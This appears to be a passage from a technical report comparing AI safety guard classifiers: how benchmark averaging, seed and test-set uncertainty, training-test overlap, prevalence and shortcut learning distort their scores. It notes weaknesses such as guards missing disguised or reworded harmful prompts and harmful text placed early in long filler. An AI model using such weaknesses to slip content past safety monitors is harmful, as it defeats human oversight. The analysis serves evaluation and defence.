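The two leading averages are almost identical, but they come from different tests, and neither paper includes the other's guard. RealGuard's average covers three tasks (prompt harm, response harm and refusal), while Shieldstral's includes two large multilingual benchmarks. Mistral also scored Qwen3Guard by averaging its strict and loose results, which doesn't match any setting a user can run.

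The gaps between the top guards are small enough that they could be due to chance, including random variation in training. The RealGuard team trained its guard with three random seeds, and the 8B version's overall average had a standard deviation of only 0.12 points. With three runs, that gives a 95% interval of about ±0.3 points, just narrow enough to exclude Qwen3Guard's 84.52.

Scores on individual datasets varied much more from seed to seed than the overall average did. The standard deviation was 1.7 points on ToxicChat and 4.1 on HarmBench prompts. For the task averages, it was 0.71 on prompts, 0.17 on refusals and 0.33 on responses. If these three averages varied independently, the overall average would have a standard deviation of about 0.27, more than twice the observed figure, and an interval of about ±0.7. The observed figure may be smaller because runs that do better on one task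 tend to do worse on another. But high and low scores may also have cancelled out by chance in these three runs, in which case the lead of 0.39 points could easily be luck. The team's significance tests compare its guard only with GuardReasoner, which the guard beats by 0.96 points at 8B.

The choice of test items is another source of chance, and repeated training does not measure it. A rough 95% interval for F1, written as a fraction, is

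F1 ± 1.96 × √(F1 × (1 − F1) × (2 − F1) / D),

where D is the number of harmful items plus the number of flagged items. For a guard with an F1 of about 82 on the usual ToxicChat test set, D is around 740 and the interval is about ±3 points. On BeaverTails, which has far more harmful items, it is a little over ±1 point. ToxicChat makes up 41% of RealGuard's prompt average, which is one third of the overall average. Its uncertainty alone therefore adds about ±0.4 points to the overall figure, as much as RealGuard's lead over Qwen3Guard.

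Two guards tested on the same items tend to fail on the same difficult ones, so the uncertainty in the gap between them is smaller than these intervals suggest. Calculating how much smaller requires each guard's verdict on every item. By the same formula, the interval for the leading guards in Harsh and colleagues' study is only about ±0.3 points, but a large test does not correct wrong or unsuitable labels.

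### Averaging by size or equally

RealGuard averages the scores within each task, weighting each dataset by its number of items, and then gives the three tasks equal weight. The second column of scores below instead weights all datasets within a task equally.

| Guard | Datasets weighted by size | Datasets weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| RealGuard 8B | 84.9 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, loose | 84.5 | 86.9 |
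| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 84.5 | 86.8 |
| RealGuard 3B | 84.3 | 86.9 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 83.9 | 86.9 |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 83.6 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, strict | 82.9 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 82.8 | 87.0 |
| WildGuard | 81.7 | 86.1 |

When all six prompt sets have equal weight, RealGuard 8B stays first, but Qwen3Guard 4B in strict mode rises from eighth to second, and the loose versions fall to sixth and seventh. Loose mode's advantage over strict mode comes from ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, which count for much less under equal weighting. With equal weights, second and seventh place are less than 0.4 points apart.

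Weighting by size favours large datasets, while equal weighting gives the smallest dataset as much influence as the largest. An operator would do better to give most weight to the datasets that most resemble the product's traffic and policy.

Artificial Analysis gave its three test sets equal weight so that ToxicChat, with 70% of the prompts, would not dominate the average. XSTest therefore supplies a third of the average with 6% of the prompts. Harsh and colleagues instead pooled all their items, which can hide a serious weakness. Qwen3Guard in strict mode caught only 55% of the 154 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden prompts, while the next four guards in the recall ranking caught all of them. The pool had 43,393 harmful items, so these misses barely affected Qwen3Guard's overall recall, which was still the highest.

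GuardBench's overall score is the plain average of six scores, one for English prompts, one for English responses, and one for prompts in each of the other four languages, so two thirds of it comes from non-English prompts. MD-Judge, a 7B guard, ranks eleventh with 74.3. On the two English scores alone it would average 86.0 and rank fifth, so a company with only English-speaking users could wrongly dismiss it based on the overall score.

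### Different winners on different sets

RealGuard 8B has the highest average in its paper but the best score on only one of the 13 tests, SafeRLHF. Qwen3Guard 4B leads on ToxicChat, GuardReasoner 3B on Aegis 1.0 and Roblox Guard on BeaverTails. WildGuard, from 2024, still leads on XSTest-Response.

The most extreme example is an older one, OpenAI's moderation API, in the prompt scores that Liu and colleagues published with GuardReasoner in 2025.

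| Test set | OpenAI moderation API, F1 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 79.0 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 63.0 |
| Aegis 1.0 | 31.9 |
| ToxicChat | 25.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 12.1 |
| HarmBench | 9.6 |

On OpenAI's own set, OpenAI's API beats GuardReasoner 8B by seven points. On HarmBench, where every prompt is harmful, its F1 of 9.6 means it caught only about 5% of them. Differences in policy probably explain much of this, since many requests for help with crimes fall outside OpenAI's categories. The API may have classified the HarmBench prompts fairly accurately under OpenAI's own policy.

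The ranking of guards can also change with the language of the prompts. *Shieldstral* reports scores by language for its two multilingual benchmarks. On English prompts, Shieldstral and WildGuard tie for first with an F1 of 91.4. On Arabic prompts, Shieldstral falls to 77.9 and WildGuard to 33.5, while GPT-OSS-Safeguard drops only from 87.7 in English to 83.9. On Indonesian prompts, Shieldstral scores 55.5 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard scores 78.5.

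The kind of harm can also affect a guard's score. In Harsh and colleagues' study, MD-Judge caught 99% of the violent items but only 43% of the profane ones, while EthicalEye, a small toxicity classifier, caught 92% of the profanity and 19% of the violence. Harassment and threats make up more than half of the benchmark, and suicide and self-harm only 0.2%, so overall recall is a very poor guide to how a guard would perform on a mental health service. Tests of 19 guards on *PolyGuard*, a domain-specific dataset (not the multilingual guard of the same name), gave a similar result. The dataset is based on policies from eight fields, including finance and law, and many of the guards' F1 scores varied widely between risk categories.

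### One name, several scores

GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B ties for first place in Mistral's comparison but ranks thirteenth of 14 in Harsh and colleagues' study. The gap is partly due to different test items. In Harsh and colleagues' study, the guard caught 81% of the HarmBench prompts but only 20% of the harmful items from RealToxicityPrompts. The guard also reasons about a policy that the user supplies, so its results partly depend on how well the tester wrote that policy. Harsh and colleagues wrote policies for particular categories of harm. Artificial Analysis wrote a single broad policy with an explicit exception for harmless mentions of sensitive topics, while guards such as Llama Guard kept their built-in policies.

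ShieldGemma also judges content against a guideline in its input. For the 2B version, Liu and colleagues report an F1 of 11.8 on 239 HarmBench prompts, and Harsh and colleagues report 89.8 on a selection of 103. The smaller selection may be easier because it leaves out copyright, cybercrime and misinformation, but a gap this large suggests that the two teams also used the model differently.

Liu and colleagues trained GuardReasoner to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, but Harsh and colleagues tested it with a simplified prompt that asked only for a one-word verdict. Its tenth place on recall therefore comes from a use that its makers did not intend.

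Providers of hosted services can also replace the model without changing the service's name. Published F1 scores for OpenAI's moderation API on ToxicChat include 25.40 and 61.41. Differences in the model version, the threshold and the ToxicChat version could each contribute to such a gap. Liu and colleagues' table lists the service only as "OpenAI Moderation", whereas Artificial Analysis identifies the model it tested as omni-moderation. Readers need the model version and the threshold to reproduce a score or tell whether it still applies.

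Scores still vary somewhat even when the guard and the dataset appear to be the same. Llama Guard 3's F1 on the 446 items of XSTest-Response is 87.7 in Liu and colleagues' table and 90.4 in *RealGuard*. This 2.7-point difference is larger than the gap between first and sixth place in *RealGuard*'s overall ranking.

### Training data from the same sources as the tests

GuardReasoner's high scores need to be interpreted with its training data in mind, because many of the test items come from the same datasets. Of its 127,544 training examples, 68% come from WildGuardMix, 21% from BeaverTails, 8% from Aegis 1.0 and 2% from ToxicChat. RealGuard continues training the GuardReasoner models on the same data. ToxicChat, Aegis 1.0 and WildGuardMix supply 71% of the test prompts in the *RealGuard* comparison, so most of the prompt average is in-domain for both guards. Of the response items, 61% come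 from BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, and another 26% from SafeRLHF, which reuses BeaverTails prompts.

Each dataset's separate training and test portions contain the same kind of text, labelled under the same policy. A guard can learn, for example, how ToxicChat's four researchers treated borderline sexual role-play and apply their standard to the test portion. Its score then measures how well it learned that standard, not how well it would classify text from a new source.

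The prompt scores in *RealGuard* suggest that this matters. Llama Guard 3 is a useful comparison because its makers did not use GuardReasoner's training mixture.

| Test set | In-domain for GuardReasoner | GuardReasoner 8B | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Yes | 78.6 | 54.0 |
| Aegis 1.0 | Yes | 90.6 | 71.9 |
| WildGuardMix | Yes | 89.1 | 76.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | No | 72.2 | 79.1 |

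GuardReasoner leads Llama Guard 3 by 12 to 25 points on the three in-domain sets but trails it by 7 on OpenAI Moderation, the only out-of-domain prompt set in the comparison that has both harmful and harmless items. RealGuard 8B scores 76.3 on OpenAI Moderation, closer to Llama Guard 3 but still behind it.

Another possible explanation for the reversal is that Llama Guard 3 flags much less than GuardReasoner, which suits the permissive labels of OpenAI Moderation. Llama Guard 3's recall across all the prompt sets is 63%, against 90% for GuardReasoner. One out-of-domain set is not enough to tell whether GuardReasoner generalises poorly or merely learned a stricter policy.

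The same question arises for Shieldstral. Mistral kept all test samples out of the training data, but trained the guard on 45.2 million text samples derived from public safety datasets. For each dataset, its researchers wrote instructions that told the model how strictly to judge, so that it would learn that dataset's threshold for labelling text unsafe. This is a sensible way to combine conflicting labels, but if the training data included other portions of the benchmark datasets, it also taught Shieldstral the standards used in the test. Released guards differ in training data, size, policy and prompt, so comparing their scores does not isolate the effect of familiar data.

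## Experiments that train on one dataset and test on another

Researchers can measure the effect of training data alone by training copies of one model on different datasets. Two studies from the University of Arizona did this with Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix and ToxicChat. They trained a separate version of a guard model on each dataset and tested every version on all three, which gives three in-domain scores and six out-of-domain ones. The tests cover only prompts.

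One of the guards is LEG, the encoder that Islam and Surdeanu trained to mark evidence phrases. Its largest version has 304 million parameters. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents the other, ARBITER, a generative guard with 8 billion parameters. ARBITER generates an argument for "safe" and an argument for "unsafe", then compares them before giving a verdict.

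### One test set, three sources of training data

These are the F1 scores of LEG large, averaged over three training runs.

| Trained on | Aegis 2.0 test | WildGuardMix test | ToxicChat test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.54 | 79.04 | 69.98 |
| WildGuardMix | 81.59 | 87.74 | 61.67 |
| ToxicChat | 78.03 | 67.52 | 78.58 |

Within a column, only the training data changes. The test items, their labels and their prevalence stay the same. On WildGuardMix, LEG large scores 87.74 after in-domain training, 79.04 after training on Aegis 2.0 and 67.52 after training on ToxicChat, so the losses of 8.7 and 20.2 points come from the training data.

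Comparing scores along a row can understate or overstate the loss from moving to a new dataset. The ToxicChat version scores almost the same on Aegis 2.0 (78.03) as on its own test set (78.58), but on Aegis 2.0 it is 9.5 points behind the version trained there. The WildGuardMix version scores 26 points lower on ToxicChat than on its own test set, but about 9 of those points are not due to leaving the training domain, because even in-domain training gets LEG large only to 78.58 on ToxicChat.

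ARBITER's scores, also averaged over three runs, follow the same pattern.

| Trained on | Aegis 2.0 test | WildGuardMix test | ToxicChat test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.23 | 84.23 | 71.81 |
| WildGuardMix | 81.85 | 89.10 | 67.98 |
| ToxicChat | 78.86 | 73.39 | 82.30 |

When tested on WildGuardMix, ARBITER loses 4.9 points if trained on Aegis 2.0 and 15.7 if trained on ToxicChat. It loses less than LEG large in five of the six out-of-domain tests, all except the one where the models are trained on Aegis 2.0 and tested on ToxicChat. Its average loss is 9.9 points, compared with 11.7 for LEG large. ARBITER is also much larger, so these tables don't show whether its smaller losses come from its reasoning or its size.

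Larger models do not reliably have a smaller gap between in-domain and out-of-domain scores. The smallest LEG, with 22 million parameters, averages 75.1 in-domain and 65.7 out-of-domain, a gap of 9.4 points. A 3-billion-parameter version of ARBITER has a gap of 12.7. Bigger models mostly score higher on both kinds of test, but they still lose about ten points when the test data comes from a different source.

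In each column, in-domain training always comes first. Aegis 2.0 is the better substitute for both WildGuardMix and ToxicChat, and WildGuardMix is the better substitute for Aegis 2.0. This order holds for all three sizes of LEG and all three language models on which Islam and colleagues built ARBITER, so it probably reflects the datasets more than any one model.

However, the datasets differ in size as well as content. WildGuardMix contributed about 87,000 examples to GuardReasoner's training mixture. ToxicChat's training half has about 5,000 prompts, of which only about 360 are toxic. A guard trained on ToxicChat may do badly on other datasets because it has seen so few toxic prompts. Neither study tested this by training on samples of equal size.

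Out-of-domain test sets also vary in how closely they resemble the training data. For every test prompt, Islam and Surdeanu found the most similar prompt in each training set. They measured similarity as the number of distinct words two prompts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the pair. About 10% of the Aegis test prompts have a near-copy in WildGuardMix's training data (similarity of at least 0.9), and only 58% have no match there above 0.3. By comparison, 99% of WildGuardMix's test prompts have no match above 0.3 in ToxicChat's training data.

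Those two pairings also produce LEG large's smallest and largest losses, 6 and 20 points. Between these extremes, shared vocabulary predicts the loss much less well. Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix overlap almost equally with ToxicChat's test prompts, but the loss on ToxicChat is 8.6 points after training on Aegis 2.0 and 16.9 after training on WildGuardMix.

### What prevalence does to these scores

ARBITER's appendix gives precision, recall and false-positive rates from a single training run, which is enough to work out how much prevalence matters. The WildGuardMix version had these results on the two datasets it was not trained on:

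| Test set | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 73.72 | 92.16 | 38.45 | 81.91 |
| ToxicChat | 56.48 | 87.85 | 5.19 | 68.76 |

This guard's F1 score is 13 points higher on Aegis 2.0 than on ToxicChat, yet it wrongly flags 38% of the harmless prompts in Aegis 2.0 and only 5% of those in ToxicChat. Its recall differs by just 4 points between the two datasets.

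Rearranging the precision formula from the start of the report gives the prevalence p in terms of precision, recall r and false-positive rate f:

p / (1 − p) = precision / (1 − precision) × f / r.

For Aegis 2.0 the right-hand side is (0.7372 / 0.2628) × (0.3845 / 0.9216) = 1.17, so p is about 54%. For ToxicChat it is (0.5648 / 0.4352) × (0.0519 / 0.8785) = 0.077, so p is about 7%.

Now suppose that ToxicChat had the prevalence of Aegis 2.0 and the guard's error rates stayed the same. Precision would be

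0.54 × 0.8785 / (0.54 × 0.8785 + 0.46 × 0.0519) = 95%,

and F1 would rise from 69 to about 91. In the other direction, Aegis 2.0 with ToxicChat's prevalence would bring F1 down from 82 to about 27. At equal prevalence, this guard does much better on ToxicChat.

Assuming constant error rates slightly favours ToxicChat, because its full test half includes more than 2,000 presumably easy prompts that the automatic filter had passed. If every false alarm fell on the remaining prompts, the false-positive rate on those would be about 10%, and F1 at 54% prevalence would be about 90.

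The prevalence of harmful prompts also affects how large a loss appears within a column. In the same set of runs, the ToxicChat version of ARBITER scored 82.2 on ToxicChat, 13.4 points ahead of the WildGuardMix version. If 54% of the prompts were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, the two would score 94.0 and 91.4, a difference of 2.6 points. When harmful prompts are rare, three extra false alarms per hundred harmless prompts can sharply reduce precision. The losses in the ToxicChat column apply to a service with that mix of traffic, but they are not directly comparable with losses on Aegis 2.0.

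### The direction of the errors

F1 does not show whether a guard's errors are mostly false alarms or misses, and that difference can help identify the cause. A guard with too low a threshold flags more of everything, so its false alarms go up and its misses go down. If a guard does not recognise harmful content in an unfamiliar form, its misses go up with no fall in false alarms.

An index from signal detection theory, d′, helps to separate these cases:

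d′ = z(recall) − z(false-positive rate),

where z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A higher d′ means that the guard separates harmful from harmless items better. If the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, moving the threshold leaves d′ unchanged. The assumption is rough, so small differences in d′ mean little. The values below follow from ARBITER's published error rates.

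| Test set | Trained on | Harmless flagged | Harmful missed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | Aegis 2.0 | 13.5% | 14.0% | 2.19 |
| | WildGuardMix | 38.5% | 7.8% | 1.71 |
| | ToxicChat | 12.6% | 26.1% | 1.79 |
| WildGuardMix | Aegis 2.0 | 12.3% | 15.5% | 2.18 |
| | WildGuardMix | 6.2% | 13.7% | 2.64 |
| | ToxicChat | 6.7% | 36.3% | 1.85 |
| ToxicChat | Aegis 2.0 | 3.0% | 22.1% | 2.65 |
| | WildGuardMix | 5.2% | 12.2% | 2.79 |
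| | ToxicChat | 2.3% | 9.7% | 3.30 |

On Aegis 2.0, the version trained on WildGuardMix flags 25 points more of the harmless prompts than the in-domain version and misses 6 points fewer of the harmful ones. It seems to use a lower threshold, but it also orders prompts by harmfulness differently from the Aegis labels. Raising the threshold would not repair the F1 score. With a d′ of 1.71, the guard could bring both error rates to about 20%, but F1 would stay near 82.

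A general tendency to over-flag does not explain the 38% either, because the same guard flags only 6.2% of the harmless prompts in WildGuardMix and 4.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which are deliberately written to look alarming. The most likely explanation is a difference in policy, with Aegis 2.0 labelling as safe some kinds of prompt that WildGuardMix labels as harmful. Relabelling the wrongly flagged Aegis prompts under WildGuardMix's rules would test this, but neither study did so.

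Comparing guards of different sizes gives some support to the policy explanation. After training on WildGuardMix, the 22-million-parameter LEG scores 81.6 on Aegis 2.0, while the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard and ARBITER both score 81.9. Two reasoning guards from NVIDIA score slightly higher, at 82.8 and 83.8. WildGuard is about 300 times larger than LEG but scores only 0.3 points higher, which makes sense if the remaining errors are mostly disagreements over what counts as harmful.

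Larger models do help in the opposite direction, when trained on Aegis 2.0 and tested on WildGuardMix. The smallest LEG scores 69.7, LEG large 79.0 and ARBITER 84.2. WildGuardMix has many adversarial prompts that disguise a request, and a larger language model is probably better at detecting kinds of disguise that were absent from its training data. The Aegis version of ARBITER also produces more false positives and more false negatives on WildGuardMix than the in-domain version, so a shifted threshold alone cannot explain its lower score.

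The ToxicChat version mostly fails by missing harmful prompts. It misses 26% of them on Aegis 2.0 and 36% on WildGuardMix, while the in-domain version misses 14% on each. Its false-positive rates are within one percentage point of the in-domain ones, so the extra misses are not offset by fewer false alarms. This suggests that it misses more prompts because the text is unfamiliar, and perhaps also because its training data contained few harmful examples.

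A narrow policy could produce the same pattern, though. A guard that perfectly learned ToxicChat's policy on toxicity and jailbreaking might let through a polite request for a disinformation campaign and still not flag harmless prompts. Miss rates by category would help distinguish the explanations, because a narrow policy should produce misses mainly in the categories it leaves out. The Arizona studies report category scores only for versions trained on WildGuardMix.

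In another experiment, Islam and Surdeanu removed four topics from WildGuardMix's training data and retrained the 86-million-parameter LEG. F1 changed by at most 1.3 points on three of the topics, including fraud and violence, but fell from 87.3 to 62.2 on copyright. Most new topics in a familiar style therefore had little effect on F1, so missing topics alone probably do not explain the 20 points that LEG large loses between ToxicChat and WildGuardMix.

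The error rates also complicate the ranking of training sets. On ToxicChat, ARBITER has a higher F1 after training on Aegis 2.0 than after training on WildGuardMix, but its d′ is slightly higher after training on WildGuardMix. If the WildGuardMix version used a threshold that flagged only 3.0% of harmless prompts, as the Aegis version does, the bell-curve model predicts that its F1 would be about 74, compared with 72 for the Aegis version. The Aegis version's higher F1 therefore seems to come from a threshold better suited to data in which harmful content is rare.

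### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A related approach is to train on many datasets and test on one that was left out. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied it to 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, covering harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary harmless text. The classifiers were linear probes, simple models that classify prompts using the internal activations of a larger language model.

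Ordinary cross-validation splits the pooled data at random, so the training data contain prompts from the same source as nearly every test prompt. With such a split, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an area under the ROC curve of 0.996. When Fomin held out whole datasets instead, it fell to 0.912. Probes on three other language models lost between 8.0 and 16.5 points. Losses varied widely between datasets. The Llama probe's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another.

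Misplaced thresholds do not normally affect the area under the curve, but this figure pools the scores of many probes, each trained with a different dataset left out. If one probe tends to score higher than another, the pooled area falls even when each ranks its own test items well. Fomin also found that the best threshold varied widely between left-out datasets, so some of the loss may come from shifts in scores between probes.

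A classifier may do well in cross-validation by recognising which dataset a prompt came from, without learning much about harm. Fomin trained a second classifier to identify the source dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so identifying the source is often enough to label a prompt correctly. However, the gap between the two procedures was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, so single-label datasets cannot fully explain it.

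Fomin then looked for the shortcuts. Of the 50 internal features with the most weight in the classifier, 14 lost at least half their weight when a particular dataset was left out of training. Removing all 14 changed the area under the curve by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

### Reliance on surface words

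*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes how a network can come to base its decisions entirely on a predictive feature that is only an artefact of its dataset. For a guard, vocabulary is an obvious candidate. If most training prompts with "bomb" or "kill" are harmful, the guard can score well by detecting those words. Cross-dataset tables cannot isolate this reliance on vocabulary, because a new dataset changes much more than the words.

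XSTest comes closer because its safe prompts use alarming words in harmless ways. LEG large's results on XSTest differ greatly depending on the data it was trained on. The miss rates here are calculated from the published F1 scores and false-positive rates.

| LEG large trained on | Safe prompts flagged | Unsafe prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 22.0% | 18.5% |
| WildGuardMix | 1.6% | 11.5% |
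| ToxicChat | 11.2% | 28.5% |

The version trained on Aegis flags 55 of the 250 safe prompts, and the version trained on WildGuardMix flags 4. The underlying model is the same, so training on Aegis must have either made it rely much more on alarming words or included too little to show when those words are harmless. The WildGuardMix version also misses the fewest unsafe prompts, so a high threshold does not explain its few false alarms.

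In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that guards trained on WildGuardMix rely much more on refusal wording in responses than guards trained on Aegis 2.0 do. This weakness is consistent with how refusals are labelled in the training data.

Other researchers have changed the words directly. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, studied keyword bias by adding words associated with one label to prompts, although adding enough words can also change what a prompt asks for. *The Illusion of Intent* removed telltale words from the text given to linear probes, and the area under the ROC curve fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 on several language models.

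A probe that had only lost its evidence would score about 0.5, the same as random guessing. A value below 0.10 means that the probe ranked most of the altered harmful prompts as safer than the harmless ones. The removal may have left the harmful prompts with mostly harmless-looking words, in which case the test reversed the cue as well as removing it. The paper's other test is easier to interpret. It pairs harmless and malicious prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent, and ordinary probes showed further weaknesses on it. The probes are much simpler than a fully trained guard, so the size of the effect may not be the same for guards.

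*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tracked the scores of released guards as they processed a text. The scores of conventional generative guards often jumped when a short suspicious fragment appeared. A jump is not necessarily a mistake, because one phrase can be enough to make a text unsafe. The paper also varied the position of the harmful part of a prompt and the amount of harmless filler around it. Several guards did much worse when the harmful part came early in a long prompt, although the request had not changed. The paper's own guard, which compares how well the whole text fits models of safe and unsafe text, was much steadier. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) addresses a similar problem in responses, with training meant to keep a guard's verdict the same when a response is reworded.

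### What improves results on another dataset

Learning to mark evidence phrases seems to improve a guard's verdicts on datasets it wasn't trained on. Islam and Surdeanu compared LEG with the same encoder trained on verdicts alone. The large LEG did better in all six out-of-domain tests, by 2.8 points on average. More than half of the total gain came from training on Aegis 2.0 and testing on ToxicChat, where F1 rose from 61.2 to 70.0. The 86-million-parameter version had the same average gain but did worse than its verdict-only counterpart in one test. Deletion tests address the separate question of whether the marked words are the real reasons for the verdicts.

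Choosing a new threshold can help too. On ToxicChat, the 86-million-parameter LEG had high recall (89.5%) but low precision (54.1%), even after in-domain training. A threshold chosen on separate development data raised its F1 from 67 to 75. Doing this requires labelled examples from the new source and, as the Aegis 2.0 results show, cannot resolve a disagreement over which items are worse.

More elaborate methods have so far improved accuracy little, if at all. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including reweighting the training examples and removing the directions in the activations that best identify the dataset. Their effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. Removing the dataset directions lowered accuracy the most, probably because they overlap with the information that separates malicious prompts from benign ones.

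The most common remedy is to train on several datasets at once. GuardReasoner 8B, which was trained on such a mixture, scores 83.1 on Aegis 2.0, 89.0 on WildGuardMix and 74.8 on ToxicChat. On each test set, it beats the two versions of ARBITER trained on other datasets but trails the version trained on the same dataset, by 4.1, 0.1 and 7.5 points respectively. The gap is smallest on WildGuardMix, which dominates GuardReasoner's training mixture, and largest on ToxicChat, which is only a tiny part of it. A mixture therefore seems to help most with the datasets that dominate it, but this comparison is only suggestive because the two guards differ in other ways.

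*GSPR* tested mixtures more directly by training one model on three increasingly broad collections, starting with Aegis and WildGuardMix alone. Adding sources generally improved its in-domain scores, but these do not show whether the guard got better at text from other sources. *DynaGuard* (2025) got its best overall results from equal parts of safety data and examples with custom rules. When trained on the custom-rule examples alone, its guard did not match the best results on safety datasets.

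A small number of examples from the new source may make a large difference. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, built Latent Guard, which uses the activations of an ordinary chat model. They averaged the activations for 100 harmful instructions and, separately, for 100 harmless ones. Latent Guard gives a new prompt the label of whichever average its activations resemble more.

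With these instructions alone, Latent Guard did badly on OpenAI's moderation set, which contains few clear requests. Zhao and colleagues then added a small number of harmful examples from the new domain to the harmful group, such as 50 from the sexual category. The table shows the share of harmful items that the version built on Qwen2 7B detected.

| Category | Latent Guard before | Latent Guard after | Llama Guard 3 |
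|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 21.5% | 94.1% | 92.4% |
| Hate | 39.5% | 91.9% | 74.7% |
| Self-harm | 50.9% | 92.1% | 72.5% |
| Violence | 37.2% | 88.3% | 75.5% |
| Harassment | 34.2% | 94.7% | 51.3% |

The version built on Llama 3 improved by similar amounts. Gains this large from so few examples suggest that the chat models' activations already contained much of the information needed, and that the original harmful centre was in the wrong place for this kind of text.

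But the results cover only harmful items. The added examples move the harmful centre towards the style of OpenAI's dataset, and the harmless passages in that dataset share the style, so Latent Guard may flag many of them too. This is a concern because, before any examples were added, the version built on Llama 2 already detected 80% to 94% of the harmful items in every category, but on ToxicChat it wrongly flagged about 65% of the safe prompts. To show that 50 examples adapt the guard, Zhao and colleagues would also need to report its false-positive rate on the harmless items in OpenAI's dataset.

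## Tests with new rules and unseen kinds of content

Testing a guard on a new dataset changes the text, the mix of items and the policy all at once. Some tests change less, either by giving the guard written rules that were not used in its training, or by leaving a whole kind of harmful content out of its training data and then testing on that content.

### Policies in the guard's input

Some guards accept a policy as part of their input. Llama Guard 3 takes the full list of categories and gives one answer for the whole list. ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian take one category at a time, so the software calls the guard once per category and treats the text as unsafe if any answer is yes. An operator can supply new rules to either kind of guard, but the guard may not apply them.

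In *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026) tested five guards, and a general chat model from the same family as each, on unfamiliar rules. The rules came from FinancialRisk, a set of 2,333 prompts labelled under eight categories for financial services, such as impartiality, misconduct and disclosure of confidential information. The familiar comparison was Aegis 2.0, whose categories resemble those in the guards' training. The table gives F1 for safe-or-unsafe verdicts.

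| Guard | Aegis 2.0, guard | Aegis 2.0, chat model | Finance, guard | Finance, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 73 | 72 | 58 | 54 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 77 | 83 | 65 | 81 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 84 | 82 | 65 | 81 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 84 | 84 | 70 | 80 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 85 | 83 | 83 | 86 |

On the finance rules, four of the five guards do worse than the chat model, by 3 to 16 points. The researchers conclude that guard training overfits. They think the guards have learned which texts were unsafe under the training policy, and that the policy in the input has too little influence on the verdict. *Towards Policy Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports the same problem in image guards and attributes it to training under a single fixed policy.

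Only one guard beats its chat model, and on the finance prompts neither of these 1B models does much better than a model that flagged everything could. The small Llama chat model has 98% recall and 38% precision on these prompts, which is possible only if at most about 39% of them are harmful. Flagging every prompt could then give an F1 score of up to 56.

The evidence for overfitting is stronger for some guards than for others. Llama Guard 3 8B has about the same precision as its chat model (80% against 79%) but much lower recall (55% against 83%), so it is worse at applying the finance rules. ShieldGemma 2B raises almost no false alarms (its precision rounds to 100%) but has a recall of only 48%, so a lower threshold might close much of the gap with its chat model. Four of the five guards beat their chat models when the task was to name the rule that a prompt broke, so guard training does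 not always make a model worse at using new rules.

### Augmented Policy Training

Augmented Policy Training tries to prevent overfitting by changing the policy during training, so that the correct answer depends on what the policy says. Liu, Baldini and colleagues started with the 24,096 training prompts in Aegis 2.0, each with its label and the same 12-category policy, and made one altered copy of each:

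1. For each of the 12,206 harmful prompts, they deleted between one and five categories at random, always keeping at least one that the prompt violated, and renumbered the rest. A question about injecting drugs might violate category 5 in the original policy and category 3 in the shortened one.
2. For harmless prompts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet looked for the category that the prompt came closest to violating and rewrote its definition so that the prompt did violate it. If no category was close, Claude added a new one. A question about whether people may eat any animal became unsafe under a new category on the ethical treatment of animals. This step produced 7,752 copies with the label changed to "unsafe".
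3. The other 4,138 harmless prompts lost random categories and kept the label "safe".

They then trained two small chat models on the originals and copies together, 48,192 examples in all. For comparison, they also trained each model on the originals alone.

| Model and training | Aegis 2.0, verdict F1 | Finance, verdict F1 | Finance, category F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, no guard training | 72 | 54 | 19 |
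| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87 | 71 | 2 |
| Augmented Policy Training | 87 | 83 | 39 |
| Gemma 2 2B, no guard training | 82 | 81 | 19 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87 | 75 | 1 |
| Augmented Policy Training | 87 | 80 | 34 |

With this training, the 1B Llama model matched Granite Guardian 8B on finance verdicts, while Gemma only regained the performance it had lost in ordinary fine-tuning. On Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful prompts that mixes familiar and unfamiliar categories, the method lowered Gemma's recall from 64% to 57%. The finance rules were also not entirely new to the project, because the researchers had validated the models on 800 other finance prompts during development.

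Llama's gain in verdicts may come partly from a higher share of harmful training examples. Step 2 only rewrites safe prompts into unsafe ones, which raises the harmful share of the training data from 51% to 67%. A guard trained on a larger share of harmful examples will tend to flag more, and Llama's recall did rise from 55% to 78% while its precision fell from 99% to 90%. The researchers also trained on duplicated originals to check whether extra data alone could explain the gain, which gave an F1 of 67. But duplication leaves the harmful share at 51%, so this check does not test whether the higher share explains the gain.

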